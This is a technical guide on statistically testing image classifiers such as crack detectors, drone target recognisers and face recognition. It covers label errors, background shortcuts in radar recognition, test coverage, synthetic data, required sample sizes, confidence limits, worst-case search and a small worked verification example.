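Wrong labels can make a network look better or worse than it is. Suppose that human inspectors label both the training discs and the test discs, and that they overlook hairline cracks in 20 of 100 cracked test discs. The network, trained on the same inspectors' labels, passes those 20 as well. If it also misses 8 of the other 80, its measured miss rate is 10 percent (8 of 80), but its true miss rate is 28 percent (28 of 100). Checking only the discs on which the network and the labels disagree would not expose the 20. The testers need a second method, such as X-rays, to check at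 least a random sample of the discs that both the inspectors and the network passed.

Dai and colleagues found the opposite effect in MS1MV3, where some people appeared under two names. A correct match between one person's two names counted as a false match, which raised the threshold. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, merging the duplicates reduced the measured miss rate from 72 percent to under 4 percent. They found the duplicates by looking for pairs of supposedly different people with implausibly high scores.

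### Recognising the vehicle or the field around it

A network can score well on a test set free of duplicates and wrong labels and still have learned the wrong thing. In shortcut learning, a network relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the data. People often illustrate this with a legend, which nobody has traced to a documented experiment, about a military network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to recognize the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. Radar target recognition provides a real case.

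Synthetic aperture radar forms an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft collects. In the 1990s, US military researchers used it to record MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images of ten types of military vehicle. In the standard experiment, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and is tested on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Networks now classify about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

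The two sets were taken at different angles, but they still have much in common. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the public images come from one location and that most types are represented by a single physical vehicle. More than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, so researchers have had decades to tune their methods to the same public test images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that most studies leave out MSTAR's decoy object. The 99 percent figure therefore measures how well a network distinguishes ten known vehicles, not its false alarm rate.

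Researchers have known since 2004 that a classifier can identify the vehicles from the ground around them, which radar engineers call clutter. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews the earlier studies. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it was right over 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Belloni and colleagues tested a network that had 98 percent accuracy on the original images. Its accuracy fell to 33 percent when they removed the clutter from the test images, and to 27 percent when they removed the vehicle instead.

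Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network, and also tried ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset in which Liu and colleagues recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The networks in each column trained and were tested on the same kind of image:

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
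| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network that scored 73.3 percent on MSTAR was given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Its score shows that the background contains information about the correct class, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured this reliance with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The players were the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background clutter. The study restored these regions to a blanked image in every possible order, recorded how much each one changed the score for the correct class, and averaged the changes. Clutter received between 27 and 50 percent of the credit in the eight networks examined. Its share was highest in the network with the best test accuracy, where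 the vehicle received only 27 percent.

Brightness partly explains this. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differed between classes, and the pattern was similar in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised this ratio, the networks relied less on clutter, although the larger ones could still use the texture of the ground.

The shortcut lowers accuracy in new scenes. The network was trained in two simple scenes, where it reached 97 percent on held-out images, and then tested in a factory area, a city and woodland. It did better there with the background blacked out, so the background had become misleading. Training on more radar data didn't fix this. SARATR-X, which had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images, classified MSTAR images with the vehicle removed even more accurately than Shaya's first network, but reached only 16.8 percent in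 new scenes.

Accuracy also depends on viewing angle. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy on ATRNet-STAR averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. In another experiment, Shaya withheld training images at the test angle for 10 of the 40 vehicle types. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network correctly identified only 9 percent of images of those types. It labelled 89.5 percent of them as types that did have training images at the test angle, so an operator would have received a definite but wrong identification.

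Testers should ask for results with only the background visible and with only the object visible, which takes two extra training runs. If the developer won't retrain the network, testers can paste the objects onto different backgrounds. In an MSTAR study that Shaya cites, a similar swap reduced accuracy to between 50 and 60 percent.

### Covering rare conditions

Ordinary footage shows many cars on clear days but few tractors in fog at dusk. To find such gaps, testers can make a grid with one cell for each combination of operating conditions. For the drone, three bands of height, three of viewing angle, two of visibility, day and night, and three kinds of vehicle give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 cells. Adding four seasons and four kinds of ground raises this to 1,728, more than most teams can fill.

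Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Here are three factors with two values each:

| Height | Time | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Day | Clear |
| Low | Night | Haze |
| High | Day | Haze |
| High | Night | Clear |

Any two values from different columns occur together in some row, so these four conditions cover the same pairs as all eight combinations. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen conditions cover all the pairs. Such a list of conditions is called a covering array. Each row still needs many images.

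The method assumes that most failures come from a few factors acting together, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. A network that fails only when high altitude, night and haze coincide would pass under all four conditions above. Testers can instead cover every set of three values, which takes more tests, or add the combinations that experts fear most. What the array guarantees also depends on which factors testers choose (*M³-Test*, 2026), because any factor they leave out goes untested.

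The Department of Defense's guidebook mentions a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage, which counts the combinations that occur in one dataset but not in another. Testers can use it to check that the independent set contains conditions that the training data lack.

Testers usually have to collect data deliberately to fill the empty cells. The drone team can schedule flights in fog and borrow a tractor, and the factory can keep every cracked disc it finds and crack some sound ones. This changes the mix of cases, so the testers should report results for each condition separately and weight them by how often each condition occurs in use. If a classifier misses 2 percent of launchers in clear air and 20 percent in fog, and fog is present 5 percent of the time, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 percent. If half the test set were collected in fog, the unweighted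 average would be 11 percent.

### When synthetic results count

Some conditions are too dangerous, rare or expensive to record, so developers simulate them or generate images with AI. Manual 5000.101 allows synthetic data in the independent test set if the test plan identifies them. Recent measurements suggest caution in assuming that a classifier that passes on synthetic images will also pass on real ones.

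Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, trained networks entirely on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles. The networks correctly classified about 87 percent of the measured MSTAR images and 93.6 percent of their simulated counterparts, even though the team had added disturbances to make the simulated images harder. A tester with only the simulated images would have seen about half as many errors as the networks made on the measured ones. When the simulation left out radar reflections between the vehicle and the ground, accuracy on the measured images fell to 78 percent.

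Testing under favourable conditions can also understate the gap between simulated and measured data. SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs simulated and measured radar images, covers only a limited range of directions, and its simulated vehicles were closely matched to the real ones. Networks trained on its simulated images reached almost 95 percent accuracy on the measured ones, but Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable setting.

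Synthetic tests may still sometimes be good enough for choosing between networks. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared real and AI-generated drone images. In a search for debris on roads, all four systems scored lower on the synthetic images, but the same system ranked first on both sets. In a test with traffic, four other detectors all scored higher on the synthetic images, and a different detector ranked first on each set. The traffic comparison has no error margins, so this difference in ranking may be partly due to chance. A separate check showed that the synthetic images contained too few small objects, which are often hard to detect.

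Test results for simple artificial disturbances seem to transfer better to real ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports correlations of roughly 0.69 to 0.86 between networks' accuracy on artificially degraded images and on images with real disturbances. This supports using artificial degradation to find the more robust network, but a correlation doesn't give the error rate needed to check a requirement.

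A realistic appearance does not reliably show that generated images are suitable for testing. Popular scores for how closely generated images resemble real ones correlate poorly with how networks perform on the generated images, according to *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025). *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) notes that a network may rely on different evidence in real and generated images, even if they look alike to a person.

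Before counting synthetic results towards a requirement, the team should run the network on real and synthetic images of the same conditions and show that the error rates agree within a preset margin. It should do this separately for each important condition and repeat it when the network or the simulator changes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that similar error rates can come from very different failures, so the team should also check that the errors themselves match. For example, if the brake-disc network misses 10 percent of both real and simulated cracks, the rates agree only by coincidence if the real misses are hairline cracks near the hub and the simulated ones are wide cracks at the rim.

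Even a good match between simulated and real results applies only to the conditions the team compared. If the team has real images in light fog but none in dense fog, its simulated results for dense fog remain predictions. A simulated failure in dense fog is still useful, because the team can use it to decide where to send the drone next.

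## How many tests are enough

Suppose the maker needs the brake-disc network to miss at most 1.7 percent of cracked discs, and the network rejects all of the first 100 cracked discs in its independent test set. This result isn't enough to show that the network meets the requirement, because a network that misses 2 percent of cracked discs would still have a 13 percent chance of rejecting 100 in a row.

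### Counting trials without an error

If a network makes errors at rate p, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting n trials right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly choose n so that a network exactly at the limit would have a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 0.1 percent, n comes to 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 trials without an error. Other limits need:

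| Limit on the error rate | Trials without an error |
|---|---|
| 5% (launchers missed) | 59 |
| 1.7% (cracked discs missed) | 175 |
| 0.1% (harmless vehicles flagged) | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Only cases that could produce the error count as trials, so testing whether the classifier meets a limit on misses requires cracked discs. If one disc in a thousand is cracked, the factory will have to make about 175,000 discs to get 175 cracked ones, unless it cracks some on purpose.

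A tester whose network passes can claim "with 95 percent confidence" that it meets the limit. This means that a network over the limit would have failed the test at least 95 percent of the time. The probability that this network meets the limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely the network was to meet the limit before the test.

To allow one error, testers add the chance of exactly one:

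(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a limit of 0.1 percent, this takes about 4,740 trials. Allowing two errors takes about 6,290.

The team must decide how many errors to allow before the test starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials, gets one error, and continues to 4,740, hoping for no more. A network with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass the original test 5 percent of the time and would fail it but pass the extended one another 2.6 percent of the time, so the total risk of accepting it is 7.6 percent. The team also cannot retrain the network after an error and keep the earlier successes. Retraining can change every weight, so the team has a new network and should start again with fresh data.

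### When the limit applies in 12 conditions

Three kinds of harmless vehicle, by day and by night, in clear air and in haze, make 12 conditions for the drone. If the team spreads 2,995 trials evenly over them, each condition gets about 250, and 250 trials without an error support an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the error rate. To support a limit of 0.1 percent in every condition, the team needs 2,995 error-free trials in each, or 35,940 in all.

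Testing each condition at the 5 percent level is enough if the buyer will reject the network unless it passes in all 12 conditions, because a network that exceeds the limit in even one condition has at most a 5 percent chance of approval. It isn't enough if the buyer plans to approve the network for whichever conditions it passes. A network exactly at the limit in all 12 has a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of passing at least one by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of conditions, which raises the requirement to 5,478 trials per condition and 65,736 in all.

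A test that allows no errors also rejects many good networks:

| True error rate | Test in each condition | Chance of passing one | Chance of passing all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | No errors in 2,995 | 55% | 0.08% |
| 0.02% | At most 2 in 6,290 | 87% | 18% |
| 0.01% | No errors in 2,995 | 74% | 3% |
| 0.01% | At most 2 in 6,290 | 97% | 73% |

A network with an error rate one-fifth of the limit would almost certainly fail the smaller test in at least one condition. A team that expects to meet the limit only narrowly will need far more data or fewer conditions. It can merge conditions if users don't need a separate claim for each, but it should do so before seeing the results.

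### Limits around a measured rate

When a test produces errors, the reader needs a range for the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates one directly from the binomial distribution. For k errors in n trials, the upper limit is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials go wrong. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more errors would occur 2.5 percent of the time. (A pass-or-fail test needs only an upper limit, so testers use 5 percent there, which for k = 0 gives the formula for trials without an error.) For 100 cracked discs, the results differ noticeably from those of the usual textbook formula, the Wald interval:

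| Discs missed | Clopper-Pearson | Wald |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 0 to 0% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.0% | −0.7 to 4.7% |
| 10 | 4.9 to 17.6% | 4.1 to 15.9% |

The Wald formula is unreliable when errors are few, as they usually are with a good classifier. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated small and moderate tests of text classifiers. Wald intervals were among the least accurate, and sometimes contained the true rate far less often than the nominal 95 percent. The same arithmetic applies to image classifiers. Clopper-Pearson limits contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, but they are somewhat wide. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, is usually narrower but lacks that guarantee, so Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice for an acceptance test.

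Biometrics testers use two rules of thumb. Under the rule of 3, if n trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because ln 0.05 is about −3. NIST (2015) gives the example of 1,000 comparisons between different people with no false match, which puts the limit at 0.3 percent. The rule of 30 is for estimating the error rate: if a test produces at least 30 errors, the true rate is within 30 percent of the measured rate, with 90 percent confidence. For an error rate of 0.1 percent, this takes around 30,000 trials, ten times as many as the rule of 3 requires for a limit of 0.1 percent.

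As NIST quoted it, the biometric testing standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 required more attempts than the appropriate rule does. But the 2006 edition, which BSI (2006) published in Britain, put both rules under a heading that assumes independent comparisons, an assumption that is often false.

### A thousand people and half a million pairs

Comparing every person in a face recognition test set of 1,000 people with every other gives 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If none produces a false match, the rule of 3 appears to support a false match rate of at most 1 in 166,500.

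Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a face, or a blurred photograph, that the software falsely matches with a tenth of all other people, and that the software makes no other false matches. About one pair in 500 includes such a person, so the true false match rate is about 1 in 5,000. But a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no such person. The team would then find no false matches in 499,500 pairs and claim a rate 33 times too low. The extra pairs don't help, because they all come from the same 1,000 people.

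The team could split the 1,000 people into 500 pairs with nobody in more than one. The rule of 3 then gives a limit of 0.6 percent, which is safe but ignores most of the comparisons. If there are some false matches to work with, resampling by person, a form of bootstrapping, makes better use of them:

1. Draw 1,000 names at random from the list of 1,000, putting each name back after drawing it. Some people will appear two or three times and about 37 percent will not appear at all.
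2. Collect all the comparisons between the people drawn. Count a comparison more often if either person appears more than once, and leave out comparisons of a person with a copy of themselves.
3. Calculate the false match rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

If one person causes most of the false matches, the rate will vary a lot between bootstrap draws, depending on how often that person appears, so the range will be wide. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), an industry scheme for devices that replace passwords, covers both bootstrapping and the rule of 3.

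Bootstrapping can't help when a test finds no errors, because every resample will also contain none. It is also unreliable when errors are few. For single proportions, Anglin addresses this by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling, which stops the range from shrinking to zero. For a claim about false matches, it is simpler and safer to go back to separate pairs.

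The same problem affects the police database test. The National Physical Laboratory found no false candidates in 3,914 searches at its higher threshold. If the searches were independent, that would support an upper limit of about 0.08 percent on the false candidate rate. But the images came from 401 volunteers. Counting each volunteer once gives a limit of about 0.75 percent, and the appropriate figure probably lies between the two.

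Video frames of one vehicle are also related. If there are m frames per vehicle, and ρ measures how closely errors on the same vehicle go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the drone films 300 harmless vehicles for ten frames each and raises no false alarm. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth 545, and the limit is 0.55 percent instead of 0.1. Without any errors the team can't estimate ρ, so it should assume 1 and count 300 vehicles. If the vehicles came from only six flights, and each flight had its own light and weather, even 300 may be too many. The team should resample by flight in that case, though six flights are too few for a trustworthy range.

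### Failure rates too low to test for

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a thousand trials. Civil aircraft requirements often allow fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that this is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. They doubted that anyone could show that a system meets this requirement.

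In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. They assumed a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

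Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. An experimental program's failure rate had fallen as programmers removed faults, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no information, the chance that a system will run for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

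t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the test results do not justify a much higher estimate.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. This exception is hard to apply to image classifiers because each test image needs a correct label, even though a computer can process stored images far faster than a camera takes them. To support an error rate of one in a billion, a team needs about 3 billion independent images, and labelling one every second without a break would take one person 95 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,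 noted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that doubts about the simulator and the method of judging its outputs then limit the reliability that testers can claim.

They also clarified that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence a team can afford to collect. Their earlier paper is often misread as setting a fixed limit. Testing alone is often feasible for a classifier whose error rate must stay below 0.1 percent, but it is very expensive at one in a million and infeasible at one in a billion.

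### Other support for a low rate

Engineers seldom start with no information, but even a record of success with similar systems leaves considerable doubt about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, and put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 86 percent, which is far from certainty for a system that could kill people. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The Air Force recogniser's failure with a new sensor and angle suggests that networks are no easier to compare.

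Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior evidence more cautiously. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) started from the fact that an assessor can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt about a claim. The assessor therefore states only a belief that they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a network's error rate is no more than 0.01 percent, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is no more than 0.1 percent. The worst case puts the 90 percent exactly at 0.01 percent and the other 10 percent just above 0.1 percent. After n trials without an error, the confidence is

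0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 percent confidence after 830 trials instead of 2,995, but the saving depends on the assessor's belief in the stricter limit. If the assessor is only 90 percent sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the remaining 10 percent of the probability could all lie just above 0.1 percent, where the network would pass almost as often. In that worst case, even a very long test would leave the confidence at 90 percent.

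Redundancy helps less than it appears to. If three programs vote and each fails once in a million runs, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, provided their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli objected that testing cannot establish this independence, because joint failures may be too rare to observe but still far too common to meet the requirement. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Networks trained on similar images may well share mistakes too.

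Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, avoid measuring how often two channels fail together. They pair a highly reliable channel with one simple enough that it may contain no faults. For example, a machine might stop if either a camera network detects a person or someone interrupts a light beam. Suppose the network misses one person in 1,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the beam's control logic contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, ignoring hardware failures. This wouldn't work with two large networks, because nobody could seriously argue that either is free of faults. A mathematical proof about a network can also complement testing, for the inputs that the proof covers.

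Often the most practical answer is to make a narrower claim. *Biometric Recognition* (National Research Council, 2010) reports that the FBI introduced an automated fingerprint system in 1999 and tracked its results for five years. Examiners had always confirmed candidates whose scores exceeded a certain level, so the FBI let the system declare those matches itself. This covered about a quarter of the matches that had previously needed an examiner. The FBI made no claim about lower scores. One weakness of this evidence is that the examiners were judging candidates the system had proposed and could have shared some of its errors.

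A narrow claim must also stay within the scale of the test. The National Research Council concluded that nobody can accurately predict performance for systems orders of magnitude larger than those already studied. The police database holds about 100 times as many images as the gallery in the National Physical Laboratory's test, so the laboratory's rates may not apply to the police database, however many searches the laboratory ran.

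### Reporting the result

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213, is a technical specification for measuring classifiers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) adopts the same text. Its reporting clause says that a report should give:

- the source, size and composition of the training data, and of the test data
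- efforts to analyse and reduce bias in the data
- how the team established the ground truth, and how reliable it is
- the counts of correct and incorrect classifications at representative thresholds
- the hardware and software used, and how long each classification takes

The list omits confidence limits. Another clause says evaluations should report tests of statistical significance or state that none were done. Such tests mainly show whether one network is better than another, so a team could follow the specification and still leave a buyer unsure whether the network meets its limit. A checklist in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) fills most of this gap by including the number of cases in each class, the rule for choosing the threshold, and a 95 percent interval with its method and unit of resampling.

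The specification also advises against using accuracy to compare networks unless the classes are reasonably balanced. Its annex gives an example with three classes:

| True class | Cases | Classified correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 436 | 400 | 91.7% |
| B | 4,305 | 3,800 | 88.3% |
| C | 223 | 65 | 29.1% |
| All | 4,964 | 4,265 | 85.9% |

A program that always answered "B" would score well on accuracy, at 86.7 percent, as does the drone network that never raises an alarm. Averaging the percentage correct in each of the three classes gives a more sensible ranking, with the classifier at 69.7 percent and the program at 33.3 percent. Even that average would be a poor basis for approval if class C were the launchers.

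A successor is on the way. ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026) became a registered draft International Standard in May 2026 and will replace TS 4213. Until then, a buyer who wants confidence limits should put them in the contract. For the drone, a usable result might read:

> At the threshold fixed before the test, the network flagged 1 of 4,800 different buses filmed by day in clear air. The one-sided upper 95 percent confidence limit on this rate is 0.099 percent (Clopper-Pearson). The footage came from 60 flights over four regions.

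The last sentence lets a reader judge whether the 4,800 trials were close to independent. If most of the buses came from two of the flights, the 0.099 percent would be too low.

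## Looking for worst-case errors and proving limits on them

A test on 4,800 buses can show that a network rarely labels a bus as a launcher, yet miss one type of bus that the network gets wrong every time it sees it from a certain angle in low sun. If that bus runs on a daily route under the drone's patrol, the error will recur every day, and an enemy who discovers such a weakness can exploit it.

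### Why the average hides the worst case

The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because they may need different methods. To measure average performance, testers can use design of experiments, a standard way of choosing a few informative test conditions. They might fly a drone at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres, fit a curve to the error rates, and use it to estimate the error rates at heights in between.

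Interpolation of this kind works for a steel beam. Some physical systems do change abruptly, as an aircraft's behavior does near the speed of sound, but engineers can use physics to anticipate the change. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a network will fail. According to the guidebook, the conditions that cause trouble can be scattered throughout the range instead of lying at its edges, so interpolation tends to make a network look more predictable than it is.

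Some arithmetic shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. Suppose that a network's score includes a sum over a million pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1 and weights of either +0.001 or −0.001. Now change every pixel by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, which nobody would notice. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about

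0.004 × 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 0.004

If every change goes in the direction that raises the sum, it moves by

0.004 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 4

The worst-case effect is a thousand times the typical effect of changes of the same size. A tester who adds random noise to photographs will almost never find it. Real networks pass many such sums through nonlinear functions, so the numbers differ, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

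This sensitivity also makes failures hard to reproduce. Two flights past the same truck never give identical pixels, so testers should save the exact image the network received. Otherwise they may be unable to show the developer what went wrong.

### Searching for failures

Suppose that the drone's classifier fails in one part in 100,000 of its operating conditions. A tester who runs 3,000 randomly chosen scenes has only a 3 percent chance of hitting the failure. Search-based testing improves the odds by using the result of each test to choose the next one. For false alarms, it might go like this:

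1. List what can vary within the operating conditions, such as height, viewing angle, haze, the position of the sun and the load on a truck.
2. Run a few hundred varied scenes that contain only harmless vehicles, and record each vehicle's score for "launcher".
3. Take the scenes with the highest scores, vary them slightly, and run them again.
4. Repeat until a score crosses the threshold or the budget runs out.
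5. Around each failure, find out how far the conditions can change before the error disappears.

Since the search takes thousands of runs, testers usually need a simulator. The Department of Defense notes that all the available tools rely on one already accredited for the purpose. A simulator may also have errors that the search will exploit. If the worst scene has a truck with an impossible shadow, the search has found a fault in the simulator. Testers should therefore try to reproduce important failures with real vehicles.

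The search works best when scores rise gradually as inputs approach a failure. If the failure is an isolated spike, neighbouring scores do not help locate it, and the search does little better than chance. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist, although a long search by a skilled team is stronger evidence than a short one.

The results also don't give an error rate. If 40 of 500 searched scenes produce false alarms, the rate in service isn't 8 percent, because the search targeted scenes likely to cause errors. The team has to estimate how often a failure's conditions occur in use to judge how much it matters. A false alarm on a common bus at noon probably rules out release, while one on a rare crane at dusk might justify approval for a narrower range of conditions.

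### Blur, weather and compression

Some disturbances are certain to occur, so testers don't need to search for them. Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a widely used set of image tests that applies 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The damage includes noise, blur, snow, fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression. Testers can run the same photographs at each level to see where the error rate starts to climb.

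The standard levels are arbitrary, so a team with a particular camera should choose its own. The factory could measure how much its lens blurs between cleanings and apply that much blur to its test photographs. If the miss rate stays near 1 percent up to a blur of two pixels and reaches 5 percent at three, the factory should schedule cleanings to keep blur within two pixels. It should also test likely combinations, since a network may be accurate under blur or poor lighting alone but not under both together.

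These tests are better for ranking networks than for estimating real error rates, and they measure only the average case. Each photograph gets one version of fog, chosen without regard to the network, and a slightly different version might cause an error.

The guidebook's metamorphic testing method comes from ordinary software engineering and can use unlabelled photographs. The tester changes a photograph in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. Rotating a photograph of a brake disc should not change the label, and lengthening a crack should never change a reject to an accept. Any violation is an error, even if the tester doesn't know whether the original disc was cracked. But a network that accepts every disc would also pass both tests, so the method can supplement tests on labelled photographs but not replace them.

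### Adversarial inputs as a test category

In the million-pixel example, an attacker would aim for the change of 4. Adversarial inputs like this belong in the test plan if somebody has the motive and the means to produce them, and the requirement should state what that person can change and what they can know.

Tampering with image files may be unlikely when the camera is inside a locked factory. An enemy who wants to deceive a drone probably can't edit its video either, but can repaint a vehicle, cover it with netting or build a decoy. Testing for these deceptions requires filming physical objects from many angles. Biometric systems have their own tests for people who try to deceive the sensor. It also matters whether the attacker has a copy of the network, can only see its outputs, or knows nothing about it.

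Specialists should do this work and adapt their methods to each system they test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences, most of which had looked strong in their developers' own tests. A report that a network "resisted adversarial attack" therefore means little unless it states which methods the testers used, how large a change to the input they allowed, how long they tried, and whether they knew how the defence worked.

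Developers can train a network on altered images to make it more robust, but the Department of Defense warns that such methods improve worst-case performance but reduce average performance. The buyer may have to decide how many extra errors on ordinary images to accept for better resistance to deliberately altered ones.

### Do coverage criteria predict faults?

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is useless for a network because a single photograph can run all of it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Later researchers added finer measures, such as how much of each neuron's output range the tests reach.

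The evidence that higher coverage exposes more faults is poor. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test images to raise coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural, and pushed the networks towards a narrower set of answers. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues suggested that earlier results had looked better because those studies searched for adversarial inputs, and the search probably found the faults regardless of coverage.

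This makes sense because a line of code often handles one particular case, so running it tests that case. A single neuron usually contributes to the score for many images, and activating it in a test shows little about how it will combine with the others. Low neuron coverage may still be a useful warning that the test images are too alike. High coverage shouldn't count as evidence for release, and the grid of operating conditions is a better guide to what the tests have left out.

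### A proof on a very small network

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification of a network is a mathematical proof that its output stays within a bound for every input in a defined set.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which might be the brightness of two patches on a disc. It has two neurons, and each uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

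h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

The network labels the disc "cracked" when the margin is positive. For the input (1, 0), both neurons output 1 and the margin is 0.5. We want to know whether a small disturbance to both inputs could change the label.

Suppose each input can move by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries these ranges through the network one step at a time. The minimum values of x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1. It stays positive, so no disturbance of this size can change the label.

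With disturbances of up to 0.2, each neuron's output could be as low as 0.6, and the same calculation gives a margin of at least −0.3. This negative bound doesn't establish whether the label can change, because the bound might be too pessimistic.

The bound is too pessimistic here. The first neuron falls to 0.6 only when x₂ is +0.2, and the second only when x₂ is −0.2. Both can't happen at once, but the interval method doesn't account for the neurons sharing an input. Since x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are always positive in this range, the two outputs add up to 2x₁. The true minimum of the margin is 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the label can't change within this range.

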